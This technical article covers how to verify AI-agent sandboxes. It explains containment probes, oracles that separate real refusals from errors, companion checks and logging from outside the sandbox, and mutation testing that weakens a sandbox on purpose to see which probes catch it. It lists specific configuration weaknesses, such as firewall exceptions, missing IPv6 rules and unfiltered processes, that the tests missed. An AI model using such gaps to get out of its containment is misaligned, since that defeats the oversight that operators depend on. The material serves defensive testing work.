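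The suite ran on Dyff, an AI assessment platform from the same research institute. Dyff runs untrusted code in a container under an ordinary user account, with limited time and resources and read-only copies of the data. A Kubernetes network policy blocks all traffic except to a few internal addresses. Another layer, gVisor, handles the container's system calls so that most never reach the host's kernel.

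| Tests | Number | How the team ran them | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading information about the system, directories and files | 19 | Directly | 16 Accessed, 3 Denied |
| Changing files and permissions | 17 | By checking access rights | Only two top-level directories writable |
| Communicating with the outside | 8 | With stand-ins for risky actions | All Denied |
| Dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down | 7 | With stand-ins for risky actions | All Denied |

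A test counts as *Accessed* if its code ran and returned what it was written to retrieve. This is strong evidence, and it was useful to the team. The suite found environment variables containing keys and IP addresses, which led to a review of whether the container needed them.

*Denied* is a weaker verdict. A test gets it by meeting a permission error or by failing to return the expected outcome for some other reason. A script with a missing import, like many of those from Code Llama, stops before it attempts anything, so it fits the definition of *Denied*. Rabin and colleagues have a third verdict, *Unknown*, for tests whose status they can't determine, but their results table lists no test under it.

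The test for hardware sensors may be a real case of this. It tries to read the temperature, fan speed and battery status, and the result was Denied. But cloud machines often have no such sensors, so there may have been nothing to read.

The eight communication tests have a similar weakness, because they may all have failed for the same reason. If the container couldn't look up host names, every test that contacts a server by name would be Denied, even without a network policy.

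The verdicts on file changes and dangerous operations also depend on inference. For example, the team checked whether the user had write access to a file but didn't try to change it. This check can mislead because, on Linux, permission to delete a file normally depends on the directory that contains it, so a user may be able to delete a file they can't write to. For dangerous operations, the team used harmless stand-ins, such as writing a little random data to see whether a program could fill the disk. Rabin and colleagues acknowledge that the stand-ins only indicate a risk. Their caution was reasonable, since they didn't yet know whether the sandbox would hold. With a disposable copy of the sandbox on a separate machine, a tester could risk trying the actual operations.

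They also ran tests on an ordinary research laptop, where all the communication tests succeeded, as did the attempts to restart or shut down the machine. The paper presents this as a warning to researchers who run untrusted code on their own computers. It is also a *positive control*, a run on a system known to be weak, which confirms that the tests can detect weakness. The results on Dyff therefore can't be explained by broken scripts, wrong addresses, or credentials that the cloud storage and messaging services reject.

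However, the laptop lacks all of Dyff's safeguards, and it differs from Dyff in other ways too. For example, it may have a Python library that Dyff's container lacks. If Dyff's network policy had been missing and the communication tests had failed only because the container couldn't look up names, the tests would still have succeeded on the laptop and failed on Dyff, as they did. The laptop run shows that something about Dyff stops the tests, but it can't show that the network policy does. To show that, the team would need to run the tests on a copy of Dyff with only the network policy removed, as in mutation testing. The paper also reports no laptop results for the file tests.

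### What a comparison of five sandboxes got right

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five products that isolate AI-generated code. Arrakis, E2B and microsandbox use small virtual machines, Daytona uses ordinary containers, and the fifth is gVisor. Each check ends in a verdict of pass, fail, partial, inconclusive or skipped, and an inconclusive verdict never counts as a pass or a fail.

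One group of 28 probes looks for leaks by comparing values read inside the sandbox with those on the host. If both show the same processor model, for instance, the sandbox is probably passing on the host's data. One of these probes compares the privileges of the current process. But in two of the sandboxes these matched without any leak, because programs there run with full privileges by default, as the test program on the host did. Andronchik and Lokhmakov marked these two results inconclusive. With only pass and fail to choose from, they would have had to report either a leak they hadn't found or a safeguard they hadn't tested.

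Some results also changed from one run to the next. A probe that compared lists of disk partitions found no leak from Daytona in one run and a leak in the next. In the first run, the host still had a disk device attached from earlier sandbox activity, so its list differed from the one in the container. The paper advises readers to treat this result as a range. A containment suite run only once could have recorded a pass because of the leftover device.

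Their most instructive mistake was to look for system-call filters only on a program's main *thread* in earlier runs. A program's threads carry out different tasks at the same time, and on Linux each can have its own filter or none. Arrakis has no filter on its main thread, so the test put it in the same category as microsandbox, which has no filter at all. A check of every thread showed that the other 32 threads in Arrakis, which do the security-critical work, all had one.

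That mistake made a product look weaker than it was, but a test can also pass when it should fail. Suppose a program starts its worker threads and then installs a filter on the main thread alone. A test that reads only the main thread will find the filter and pass, even though the workers, and any commands they start for an agent, run without one. To catch this, the test has to check every thread or attempt a forbidden call from the process that runs the agent's commands.

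Even a check of every thread shows only that a filter exists. The filter in E2B allows 55 system calls and the one in gVisor allows 84, but a filter that allowed every call would pass the same check. Andronchik and Lokhmakov say that this part of their study doesn't test whether any layer blocks an attack. They also leave libkrun, the software underneath microsandbox, out of their ranking by published vulnerabilities because, although it has none, nobody seems to have looked very hard for them.

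### Pairing each blocked action with one that must succeed

The simplest way to resolve an ambiguous refusal is to try a similar action that should succeed. *DreamBench-SWE* and the rebuilt Kubernetes tests do this. So does *Permission Denied* (2026), which evaluates coding agents in restricted environments. Before the agent starts, a suite confirms that each restriction blocks its target and that known workarounds fail. It also runs "enablement" probes to confirm that permitted operations still work.

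*Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, describes a check that illustrates the need for a pair. When each sandbox starts, it tries to connect to three metadata addresses, which cloud providers use to give a machine information about itself, often including temporary credentials. If any address responds, the run stops. No response counts as a pass, so on its own the check would also pass if the network were down or an address were mistyped. Someone would probably notice a dead network soon, because the agent needs a connection to the training system, but a mistyped address could go unnoticed for months.

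The allowed action should share as much as possible with the blocked one, including the program, the protocol and the user account. The account matters because some safeguards depend on it. In *RecreationWorld* (2026), a set of environments for agents that operate computers, the Ubuntu firewall filters outbound traffic by the agent's user ID, so a probe under an administrator's account would test different rules. The *RecreationWorld* probes run under the agent's own account.

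For the company's suite, the pairs could look like this:

| Probe | Another reason for the expected result | Companion check that must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connect directly to an outside host | curl is missing | Connect directly to the proxy with curl |
| 3. Ask the proxy for an unlisted host | The proxy is down | Ask it for the package registry (probe 4) |
| 9. Open a file that only root may read | The file doesn't exist | Look up the file's owner |
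| 11. Search the environment for keys | The search pattern is wrong | Add a dummy key and find it |
| 12. Request a private repository without a login | The repository's name is misspelled | Open it with a login from outside the sandbox |

The last pair is easy to overlook. Code hosts such as GitHub answer "not found" when someone without access requests a private repository, to avoid revealing that it exists. If the company renames the repository, probe 12 will pass from then on, whatever credentials are in the sandbox.

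To confirm that the outside host in probe 1 is up, the tester has to send the same request from an unrestricted machine at about the same time, because a companion check inside the sandbox can't show this. Probe 10 has no companion check in the reference sandbox because the ordinary account can't mount anything there, so the tester has to change the sandbox to find out whether the probe works.

### Observing from outside the sandbox

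A script inside the sandbox can detect only the replies that reach it. Suppose the firewall blocks incoming UDP packets but lets outgoing ones through. Probe 13 sends a UDP request, receives no reply and passes, even though a packet large enough to carry a password or a key has left the sandbox.

To catch this, the company can run the outside host itself and log everything that arrives. Each probe should send a new random number so that the tester can match it to a log entry. The tester should also send a packet from an unrestricted machine and check that it appears in the log, because an empty log could mean either that the sandbox is secure or that the logging is broken.

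Research on ordinary software gives some indirect support for this. Programmers often replace an outside component, such as a mail server, with a stand-in called a *mock*, which records what the program sends it. *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025) compared checks on these records with ordinary checks on a program's results, using deliberately faulty copies of the programs. In 138 of 240 test cases (58%), the checks on the mocks caught at least one fault that the ordinary checks missed. In 109 of those 138, the ordinary checks also caught a fault that the mock checks missed, so a suite needs both.

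The tester can also check the firewall, since Linux firewalls can count the packets that match each rule. If the count for rule 2 rises when probe 1 runs and nothing else is sending traffic, the tester knows that rule 2 rejected the attempt. Singh and colleagues argue that a claim of containment requires a record that the relevant control was active during the run. A rule's packet count is an easy way to provide one.

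Planted credentials that raise an alarm when used extend this kind of observation to everyday operation. But *Honeypots for AI Agents* points out that they don't prevent anything and work only where somebody has planted them.

### Requiring the right reason for a refusal

An oracle should accept only the refusal that the safeguard is supposed to produce. In *Permission Denied*, a request for a blocked domain returns the web error code 403 ("forbidden"), and a direct connection fails with "connection refused". A script can check for exactly these results. It can also tell a missing program from a blocked connection, because the shell returns exit code 127 if it can't find curl, while curl returns 7 if it fails to connect and 28 if it times out. Checking codes also avoids the false alarms caused by matching the wording of messages.

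Some reasons are ambiguous, however. Websites can also return 403, in which case the request has already left the sandbox. A host also refuses connections to any port where no program is listening, and the script then gets the same error as when a firewall rejects the connection. The company therefore needs to run the outside host itself, with a program listening on the right port.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that two sandboxes, gVisor and Daytona, got the same score for different reasons. They sent ten standard commands to the hardware devices visible inside each sandbox and counted how many the devices recognized. Both scored three out of ten. In gVisor, the software recognized only those three commands and rejected the rest. In Daytona, another safeguard stopped the probe from opening 21 of the 25 devices it tried, so most devices never received a command. If that safeguard were misconfigured,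 Daytona's score might change while gVisor's stayed the same.

### Timeouts, skips and errors

Whatever the oracle can't explain needs a verdict of its own. The company can use the one that Jeon added to a release gate, "unable to determine", and stop the release whenever it appears. For probe 1, the rules would be:

| Observation | Verdict |
|---|---|
| curl fails to connect, the count for rule 2 rises, the outside host records nothing, and the companion checks succeed | Pass |
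| The outside host records the probe's random number | Fail |
| curl is missing, the attempt times out, the name lookup fails, a companion check fails, or the probe doesn't run | Unable to determine |

*RecreationWorld* similarly discards the whole run if an isolation check fails, instead of giving the model a low score.

Rule 3 of the company's firewall drops packets without a reply, so probe 13 times out even when nothing is wrong. If every timeout blocks a release, probe 13 will block every release. The company could change rule 3 so that the firewall sends a rejection, as rule 2 does. If it prefers silent drops, it has to judge probe 13 by the packet count and the log of the outside host.

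"Unable to determine" can count as a failure in a release decision, because it only delays the release, but it can't when the tester is checking whether the suite detects a weakness. *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026) describes a case where this kind of counting produced a false result. The author had written a program that verifies bundles of evidence, and damaged it in 119 ways, one at a time, to see how many of the changes the tests would catch. The score was 119 out of 119, but two tests were already failing on the undamaged program, and the measuring tool counted any failed run as a catch. The score would have been the same if the tests couldn't detect any of the damage.

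Similarly, if curl is missing and errors count as failures, probe 1 will fail on a sandbox without a firewall, and the company will think it detected the missing firewall. The tester should first confirm that every probe passes on the reference sandbox, then credit a probe with detecting a weakness only if its verdict is a fail rather than an error.

### Code that nobody would miss

A direct way to find out whether tests depend on a piece of software is to remove it and run the tests again. Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner did this with single functions in Java programs. Their paper, *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (2016), introduced the term *pseudo-tested* for a function that the tests run but whose entire body can be removed without making any of them fail.

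The paper's example is a small calculator that starts at 0. The test adds 6 and checks that the result is even. The test runs every line of the program, so coverage is 100%. If the addition function does nothing, the value stays at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

Niedermayr and colleagues applied the idea to 14 open-source projects. They deleted the body of each function that returns nothing. For each function that returns a value, they made two versions that always return a fixed value, such as true in one and false in the other. They called a function pseudo-tested only if no test failed on any altered version of it. In projects with unit tests, which check small pieces of a program, an average of 11% of the functions they examined were pseudo-tested. In projects with system tests, which run the whole program and check the final result, the average was 35%, ranging from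 6% to 71%.

Containment probes are more like system tests, since each one sends an action through the whole sandbox and checks the result. The highest figure, 71%, was for LittleProxy, a web proxy. That rate may not apply to a sandbox's safeguards, especially since the average for system tests comes from eight projects, some with very few tests. But a company that wrote its own proxy has reason to try the experiment on it.

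Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, repeated the work on 21 projects. Of the 28,808 functions they examined, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and every project had some. Several of their examples have close counterparts in containment testing:

- A function in Apache Commons Collections exists only to refuse an operation, which it does by raising an error. The test attempted the operation and ignored any error, so it also passed when there was no refusal.
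- In Amazon's software kit for its cloud services, the check was inside a function that the program was supposed to call. When the program no longer called it, the check never ran, and the test passed.
- Apache Commons IO has a function that copies data to two places. The test checked that the two copies were identical, which was still true when both were empty.

All three teams accepted a corrected test. The fix for the first test was a single line that makes it fail if the program gets past the forbidden operation.

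Another example comes from AuthzForce, which decides whether to grant requests for access. One of its functions raises an error if it receives fewer than two inputs. Six tests run this function, but all of them supply enough inputs, so none triggers the error. The researchers also made five smaller changes to the function, and the tests caught two of them, both because the function raised the error on valid input. The tests could detect that the function was rejecting valid input, but not that it had stopped raising the error altogether.

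Not every such function deserves a better test. Vera-Pérez and colleagues reviewed 101 of them with the developers of three projects, and the developers thought only 30 were worth the effort. The share should be much higher for a sandbox, because if removing a safeguard changes no test result, the safeguard is either untested or unnecessary, and the company would want to know which.

The same experiment on the company's sandbox takes six runs, each with one safeguard switched off. Without the outbound rule, probes 1 and 2 reach their host and fail. Without the system-call filter, all the probes still pass, so the filter is pseudo-tested. These runs find only the crudest gaps. *Mind the Gap* (2023) compared removing whole functions with finer measures on well-tested Java code. It concluded that removing whole functions may help early on, when entire functions lack tests, but is of little use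 to developers once the gaps are subtler. The probes miss the forgotten exception for port 8443, and switching off whole safeguards wouldn't reveal this subtler kind of gap.

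## Weakening the sandbox on purpose and counting what the tests catch

An enabled safeguard can still have a hole, such as a forgotten firewall exception for port 8443. A tester can check whether a suite detects mistakes this small by making them deliberately, one at a time, and running the suite on each altered sandbox. Programmers have used this method on code since the 1970s and call it *mutation testing*. A *mutant* is a copy of the reference sandbox with one deliberate weakness. The suite *kills* a mutant if at least one test fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant *survives*.

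### The procedure

1. Run the suite on the reference sandbox, where every test must pass.
2. Make the mutants. Each is a fresh copy of the reference sandbox with one change. If a copy lacked both the firewall and the system-call filter, probe 1 would fail because of the firewall, and the tester would learn nothing about the filter.
3. Confirm that each weakness is live, meaning that something the sandbox should block now gets through. This takes a check that isn't part of the suite.
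4. Run the suite on each mutant, with the same probes, oracles and time limits as on the reference sandbox.
5. Record whether the mutant survived and which probes failed. Only a verdict of "fail" kills a mutant, not "unable to determine".
6. Compute the score, leaving out two kinds of mutant. *Invalid* mutants never started. *Equivalent* mutants have a change that makes no difference to anything the sandbox is required to prevent.

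If the tester made M mutants, of which I are invalid, E are equivalent and K were killed, the *mutation score* is

K / (M − I − E).

A score of 100% means that the suite is adequate for this particular list of weaknesses.

### Keeping the weak copies harmless

A mutant has a real hole that an AI agent might use, so the tester runs only scripted probes in it.

The company runs each mutant on its own virtual machine and deletes the machine afterward. A second firewall surrounds the whole experiment. No mutant changes this firewall, and the tester checks that it works before each session. All the credentials are dummies. For example, the code-host login opens only a private repository containing an empty file.

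However, if probe 1 tries to reach a real website, the second, outer firewall will block the connection even when the mutant's own firewall allows it, and the mutant will look secure. The targets therefore have to be inside the outer firewall. The company needs stand-ins for the outside host and for a machine on the company network, as well as copies of the package registry and the code host. The stand-in for the outside host needs a program listening on every port the tests use. Each target needs an address that the sandbox's rules treat like the real one.

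The weak configurations also have to stay inside the experiment. Trail of Bits' *Mutation testing for the agentic era* mentions that earlier tools left altered files in code repositories. An altered configuration left behind this way could weaken the sandbox that runs the company's agents. It is safer to generate the weak configurations in a separate place and to compare the real configuration with the reference at the end.

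### Choosing the weaknesses

A *mutation operator* is a rule for making one kind of change. A typical operator for code replaces a plus with a minus. Policies need different operators, and several research groups have proposed sets of them.

*A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (Martin and Xie, 2007) defines eleven operators for XACML, a standard language for policies about who may access what. Eight make some condition in the policy always true or always false, to imitate the effect of a typo. One reverses a rule's decision, and two change how the policy settles conflicts between rules. *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies* (Xu, Shrestha and colleagues, 2022) lists fourteen operators for the current version of the language, including some that remove or reorder rules.

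*A Generic Metamodel For Security Policies Mutation* (Mouelhi, Fleurey and Baudry, 2008) defines operators that work in any rule-based policy language. They add a rule, remove one, change its type (for instance, from permission to prohibition), or replace one of its parameters. In the paper's example, only the director of a library may create accounts, and replacing a parameter of that rule could give students the same right.

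*First Step Towards Automatic Correction of Firewall Policy Faults*, by Chen, Liu and colleagues, distinguishes five types of firewall fault: rules in the wrong order, missing rules, wrong conditions, wrong decisions, and old rules that someone should have deleted. According to the paper, rules often end up in the wrong order because someone adds a new one at the top of the list without considering those below it.

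All these operators change the text of a policy and assume that a working program will apply it. A sandbox can also fail when its rules are correct, for example if the firewall loads them too late. A list for sandboxes needs operators for both:

| Operator | Example | How it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Rule deleted | The firewall rule that drops UDP and ICMP is gone | Someone removes a rule that looks unused |
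| Range widened | The firewall allows TCP to the whole company network, not only to the proxy | The proxy's address keeps changing |
| Default changed from deny to allow | The proxy forwards requests for unlisted hosts | A debugging setting stays on |
| Rule order swapped | A rule that allows the company network moves above one that blocks the payroll server | Someone adds a rule at the top |
| Empty list read as "no limit" | The proxy loads an empty host list and forwards everything | The list is missing from a new release |
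| One address family forgotten | The firewall has no IPv6 rules | The author thought only of IPv4 |
| Mount made writable | The agent can change the shared data | An installation once needed to write there |
| Privileges not dropped | Commands run as root | A new container image lacks the user setting |
| Filter missing on one process | Install scripts run without the system-call filter | The filter covers only the agent's shell |
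| Safeguard started late | The firewall loads its rules 20 seconds after the container starts | Two services start in parallel |
| Safeguard lets traffic through when it crashes | The proxy forwards requests unchecked after its filter stops | Someone wanted to avoid interruptions |
| Credential added | A key is in an environment variable | A developer saves an image after testing by hand |

Several of the published operators can also make a policy stricter, for example by turning a permission into a prohibition. The company leaves out these changes because its score is about weaknesses.

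Not every operator is useful for every sandbox. The company's firewall has only three rules: allow TCP to the proxy, reject other TCP, and drop everything else. Swapping the first two would cut off the proxy. Swapping the last two, or deleting the second, would still block the same traffic, but blocked TCP attempts would time out instead of being rejected.

### Results from access-control policies

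Martin and Xie produced 906 mutants by applying their operators to 11 policies, five of them from Fedora, a system for managing digital collections. They compared three sets of test requests for each policy: 50 random requests, a small selection of these with the same coverage, and a set from a tool called Cirg, which looks for requests that get different answers from two versions of a policy. On average, the random requests killed 47% of a policy's mutants, the selection 38%, and Cirg's requests 59%.

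Low coverage was again more informative than high coverage. For one policy with 15 rules, the random requests triggered no rules and killed none of the 82 mutants. Cirg's 15 requests triggered every rule and killed 79. The random requests triggered every rule in 8 of the 11 policies, but killed between 44% and 78% of the mutants, depending on the policy.

All three sets averaged under 11% on mutants that change how the policy settles conflicts. Martin and Xie show how serious such a change can be with a policy in which one rule denies three named users a certain action and the next permits everything. The three users can't perform the action if the first matching rule decides, but they can if any permission overrides a denial. A test detects the change only if it tries that action as one of the three users, because all other requests get the same answer as before.

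Xu and colleagues worked out such conditions for every operator on their list, in terms of reaching the fault, infection and propagation. If no possible request meets all three, the mutant is equivalent. For example, in a firewall that applies the first matching rule, swapping two neighboring rules changes the outcome only for packets that match both rules and no earlier rule, and only if the two rules disagree. A suite without such a packet can't detect the swap, even if it triggers every rule.

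They also collected mutation scores from earlier experiments. Suites designed to cover every rule scored between 50% and 63.6% in one study, and as low as 26% on some policies in a later one. A much stricter criterion requires tests to show that each part of a condition can change the outcome by itself. Suites that met it scored at least 97.7% in the first study but only 50% on some policies in the later one. A good score on one policy is therefore weak evidence of how the same method will do on another.

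In *Model-Based Tests for Access Control Policies*, Pretschner, Mouelhi and Le Traon built some tests only from the lists of possible roles, permissions and circumstances, and these did no better than the same number of random tests. Some of the pairwise tests built from the policy's own rules did better than random ones. This is limited support for deriving tests from the policy, because most of the paper's mutation operators alter existing rules, which gave tests aimed at those rules an advantage. If the reference sandbox has no IPv6 rules, there are none to mutate, and only a test written from the sandbox's aims will show that they are missing.

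The scores in these studies may also be higher than a containment suite would get with equally good tests. Martin and Xie submitted each request to a program that evaluates policies, and counted a mutant as killed whenever its answer differed from the original policy's. A containment suite instead has to infer the firewall's decision from its effects, which the suite's oracle may miss.

### Confirming that a weakness is live

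A surviving mutant shows a gap in the suite only if the change actually weakened the sandbox. The tester may have edited the wrong file, the firewall may still be using its old rules, or another rule may cancel the change. Pretschner and colleagues dealt with the last problem by giving an altered rule a higher priority than any rule it conflicted with.

*Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (Rehan, 2026) describes a more general check that mutates the written instructions of AI agents rather than sandboxes. It covers four agents, including one for customer service and one for approving expenses. Each agent has a list of six or seven possible faults, such as acting without checking the customer's identity. A language model that never sees the tests rewrites the instructions to produce each fault.

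A separate test case, called an *activation probe*, then checks that the agent's behavior has changed in the intended way. If it hasn't, the model tries again, up to five attempts in all. Activation probes aren't part of the suite, so their detections don't count as kills. The fault took effect in 87% of cases, and Rehan left the rest out of the score.

In the first versions of the agents, the tests missed two of the faults that took effect. They missed an agent that invented numbers in one of three runs, and one that skipped looking up the standard procedure for an incident, in both runs that reached this stage. Without the activation probes, Rehan couldn't have told whether the tests had missed these faults or the faults had never taken effect.

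Rehan acknowledges that leaving out the other 13% is a weak point. The instructions may have kept those faults from taking effect, or the faults may have been real weaknesses that neither the activation probe nor the suite could detect. A suite that kills every mutant that activates scores 100%, but if all the excluded mutants were real weaknesses that the suite missed, its score would be 87%.

Sandbox testers are in a better position because they can usually find out why a change had no effect. If the mutant contains a mistake, the tester should fix it rather than exclude it. If nothing is wrong with the mutant, the tester can run the suite on it anyway and decide later whether it is equivalent.

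Checks on a sandbox should test its behavior, just as Rehan's probes test what the agent does rather than what its instructions contain, because a configuration file may list an exception that the running firewall never loaded. For the exception at port 8443, the tester opens a connection from inside the mutant to the stand-in host on that port and confirms in the host's log that it arrived. For a firewall that starts late, the check sends a packet every second from the moment the container starts. For a proxy that stops checking requests after a crash, the tester has to crash the proxy's filter and then request an unlisted host. Each check should also run on the reference sandbox, where the attempt must fail.

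If the mutant survives, its live check is a good first draft of the missing probe.

### The company's 24 mutants

The company now has thirteen probes, with companion checks, and it makes 24 mutants to try them on:

| No. | Safeguard | Weakness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outbound rule | No firewall rules at all | Killed by 1, 2, 13 |
| 2 | Outbound rule | Rule 2 allows TCP instead of rejecting it | Killed by 1, 2 |
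| 3 | Outbound rule | Rule 3 deleted, so UDP and ICMP get through | Killed by 13 |
| 4 | Outbound rule | Rule 1 allows TCP to every address | Killed by 1, 2 |
| 5 | Outbound rule | Rule 1 allows TCP to the company network | Survived |
| 6 | Outbound rule | Exception for port 80 above rule 2 | Killed by 2 |
| 7 | Outbound rule | Exception for port 8443 above rule 2 | Survived |
| 8 | Outbound rule | Exception for port 8443 below rule 2 | Survived (equivalent) |
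| 9 | Outbound rule | No IPv6 rules | Survived |
| 10 | Outbound rule | Rules load 20 seconds late | Survived |
| 11 | Outbound rule | An IPv6 rule contains an IPv4 address | Didn't start |
| 12 | Proxy | Empty host list read as "no limit" | Killed by 3 |
| 13 | Proxy | Unlisted hosts allowed by default | Killed by 3 |
| 14 | Proxy | Requests go through unchecked after a crash | Survived |
| 15 | Read-only mounts | System directory writable | Survived |
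| 16 | Read-only mounts | Shared data directory writable | Killed by 6 |
| 17 | Read-only mounts | Every directory writable | Killed by 6 |
| 18 | Unprivileged user | Commands run as root | Killed by 8, 9 |
| 19 | Unprivileged user | The account can read any file, as root can | Killed by 9 |
| 20 | System-call filter | No filter | Survived |
| 21 | System-call filter | No filter on install scripts | Survived |
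| 22 | System-call filter | Typing error in the filter file | Didn't start |
| 23 | No credentials | Dummy key in a variable named "API_KEY" | Killed by 11 |
| 24 | No credentials | Saved login for the code host | Killed by 12 |

Mutants 11 and 22 are invalid. In both, a program rejected a faulty file and the sandbox didn't start, so no agent could run in it. An engineer who made the same mistake would notice immediately.

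The suite killed 13 of the other 22 mutants. The live checks had confirmed 21 of the 22 but found no difference between mutant 8 and the reference sandbox. Mutant 8 adds an exception below rule 2, which rejects every TCP connection that isn't to the proxy, so the firewall never reaches the exception and the mutant is equivalent to the reference. Mutant 7 has the same exception one line higher, where it takes effect, so it is a real weakness. Excluding mutant 8 leaves 21 mutants, for a score of 13/21, or 62%.

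Different ways of counting give noticeably different scores:

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out invalid and equivalent mutants | 13/21 | 61.9% |
| Leave out only the invalid ones | 13/22 | 59.1% |
| Leave out none | 13/24 | 54.2% |
| Count the invalid ones as killed, leave out the equivalent one | 15/23 | 65.2% |
| Count the invalid ones as killed, keep the equivalent one | 15/24 | 62.5% |

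The last method comes close to the correct score only because its two errors nearly cancel out. It is also an easy mistake to make, because a script that treats any unsuccessful run as a kill will count a sandbox that didn't start as one. The third method follows Trail of Bits' earlier article, which divides the number of mutants caught by the number generated. Published scores differ in the same way. Martin and Xie left equivalent mutants in their totals, so their percentages are slightly too low. Tuglular and Gercek, in *Mutation-Based Evaluation of Weighted Test Case Selection for Firewall Testing* (2011), made 126 mutants of a university laboratory's firewall, discarded one that was the same policy as the original, and divided by the rest.

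Equivalent mutants seem to be fairly rare in policies. Pretschner and colleagues point out that altering an existing rule always changes the policy's behavior unless the policy has redundant rules. Martin and Xie found such redundancy in a policy set that contained two identical policies, so removing one had no effect. They also used a program called Margrave to look for equivalents, and it flagged fewer than 1% of the mutants, all of which changed how rules or policies combine. But Margrave couldn't analyze every feature of the policy language, so it may have missed some, and the mutants it flagged weren't necessarily equivalent.

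Mutants 15 and 20 belong in the score because the live checks showed that both weaknesses are real. The system directory contains a cache folder that any account can write to, and the filter is supposed to reject other system calls that an ordinary account can make. A company that wants a better score might still call these survivors equivalent, since the agent's ordinary account can't do what probes 5 and 10 attempt, even without the safeguard. Leaving out both would raise the score to 13/19, or 68%. The company should therefore record a reason for every mutant it excludes, so that someone else can check it.

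The overall score also hides large differences between safeguards:

| Safeguard | Killed | Mutants counted |
|---|---|---|
| Outbound rule | 5 | 9 |
| Proxy | 2 | 3 |
| Read-only mounts | 2 | 3 |
| Unprivileged user | 2 | 2 |
| System-call filter | 0 | 2 |
| No credentials | 2 | 2 |

The suite covers all three firewall rules but misses four of the nine weaknesses in the firewall. It can't detect either weakness in the system-call filter. There are so few mutants that catching one more would raise the overall score by almost 5 percentage points, so the list of mutants the tests missed is more useful than the score. The next step is to find out why each of the eight real weaknesses went undetected.

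### Keeping the cost down

The company's experiment is quick. If a fresh sandbox takes a minute to start and the suite takes two minutes, 24 mutants take 72 minutes on one machine, or less on several. But the time grows with the number of rules. Tuglular and Gercek made a mutant for each field of each rule, so they got their 126 mutants from a firewall with 21 rules of six fields each. With the same method, a firewall with forty rules would give 240 mutants, and testing them would take 12 hours on one machine. Large programs take even longer. Trail of Bits calculates that 1,000 mutants with a five-minute suite take 83 hours.

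Testing fewer mutants saves time. Martin and Xie mention a study of ordinary programs in which a random 10% of the mutants was only 16% less effective than the full set for judging tests. Random sampling suits a large set of similar mutants better than a small, varied one. If the company sampled 24 of its 240 firewall mutants and its tests killed 62% of them, the margin of error would be almost 20 percentage points either way. The sample might also miss the few mutants that differ from the rest. It would be safer to include at least one mutant from every operator for each safeguard the operator fits, and to sample only among similar mutants.

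Some operators are also more informative than others. In another study that Martin and Xie cite, 5 of 22 operators for programs gave almost the same result as all 22, with a quarter of the work for small programs and as little as a fiftieth for larger ones. *Mutation Analysis for Security Tests Qualification* (Mouelhi, Le Traon and Baudry, 2007) used a library program to rank operators for security policies by how hard their mutants were to kill. Easy mutants take time and can raise the score. In the company's list, three pairs of mutants were each killed by the same probes: 2 and 4, 12 and 13, and 16 and 17. With only one mutant from each pair, the score would be 10/18, or 56%.

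Trail of Bits' tools save time by testing the most drastic changes first. If the tests still pass when a line of code is removed, they will probably also pass when that line is slightly changed, so the tools skip the smaller change. Similarly, once mutant 20, which has no system-call filter, has survived, the company doesn't need to run mutant 21, which lacks the filter only on install scripts. But it should still count mutant 21 as a survivor. Dropping it from the total would raise the score to 13/20, or 65%, even though the suite hasn't improved.

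A tester can also run the most relevant tests first. For a firewall mutant, these are probes 1, 2 and 13. If one fails, the mutant is dead and the other probes aren't needed. If all three pass, the tester runs the full suite, because a probe for another safeguard might still fail. The tools described in *Mutation testing for the agentic era* support this two-stage run and save the results in a database, so an interrupted run can continue where it stopped.

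Mutating only what has changed saves the most time. Google's engineers have described a system for ordinary code that creates mutants only in the lines a proposed change touches, at most one per line, and shows the surviving mutants to the change's reviewers. The company could do the same with its sandbox configuration. When someone edits the proxy's host list, the tester makes a few proxy mutants and has the results within minutes. The full set still has to run regularly, perhaps once a week, because a change to one safeguard can affect the tests of another. For example, giving the agent's account more privileges could make the system directory's mount matter much more.

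After the run, someone has to go through the survivors. For long lists, Trail of Bits recommends having an AI agent review filtered results, and estimates that this gives 80% of the insight for 1% of the manual work. The article describes no experiment behind these figures. It also treats a cluster of survivors in one place as a strong sign of a bug, and an isolated survivor in a minor function as probably unimportant. An isolated survivor deserves more attention in a sandbox, because a single firewall exception can let data out.

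Surviving mutants can also reveal faults in the original code. When Trail of Bits audited Arkis, a financial protocol that runs on a blockchain, its engineers found that no test failed when they disabled a line that copied an amount from user-supplied data. They looked into why and discovered that the program used this amount without checking it against the tokens transferred, which attackers could have exploited to drain funds. If a mutant of the proxy survives, the tester should therefore read the proxy's original code or rules as well as the tests.

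This is also why it is risky to have an AI agent write new tests until every mutant is killed. Trail of Bits describes a program that acts when a priority is 2 or more. A mutant that acts only when the priority is above 2 passes every test. An agent could kill this mutant by adding a test that requires the program to act at exactly 2. But if the original condition was wrong, the new test would make the mistake part of the expected behavior. As with probes recorded from a running sandbox, someone has to check each new expected result against the safeguard table.

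## Finding out why some weaknesses go undetected

Mutants 7 and 20 both survived the company's suite, but for different reasons. No probe tries port 8443, where mutant 7 has its firewall exception. Probe 10 attempts a call that the filter missing from mutant 20 would have rejected, but the agent's account can't make that call anyway, so the probe passes even without the filter. The tester can't tell from the list of passes which problem a survivor has, and the wrong repair won't expose the weakness. For example, no improvement to probe 1's oracle would reveal the exception at port 8443.

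### A suite that passed the usual check

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, show how to find out why some weaknesses go undetected. They tested part of a chat interface for AI agents, not a sandbox. This part keeps a user's list of messages up to date, although updates about a message can come through several channels and can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order.

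Xu and Tao wrote eleven checks and two versions of this software, one correct and one with six defects at once. The correct version passed all eleven checks. The defective one failed eight, and one check couldn't run on it. Xu and Tao regard this as the usual evidence for such a suite, and it looks convincing.

Then they made copies of the correct version, each with one defect. One copy lacked the guard that recognizes events already received. It passed all eleven checks, including two written specifically for repeated events.

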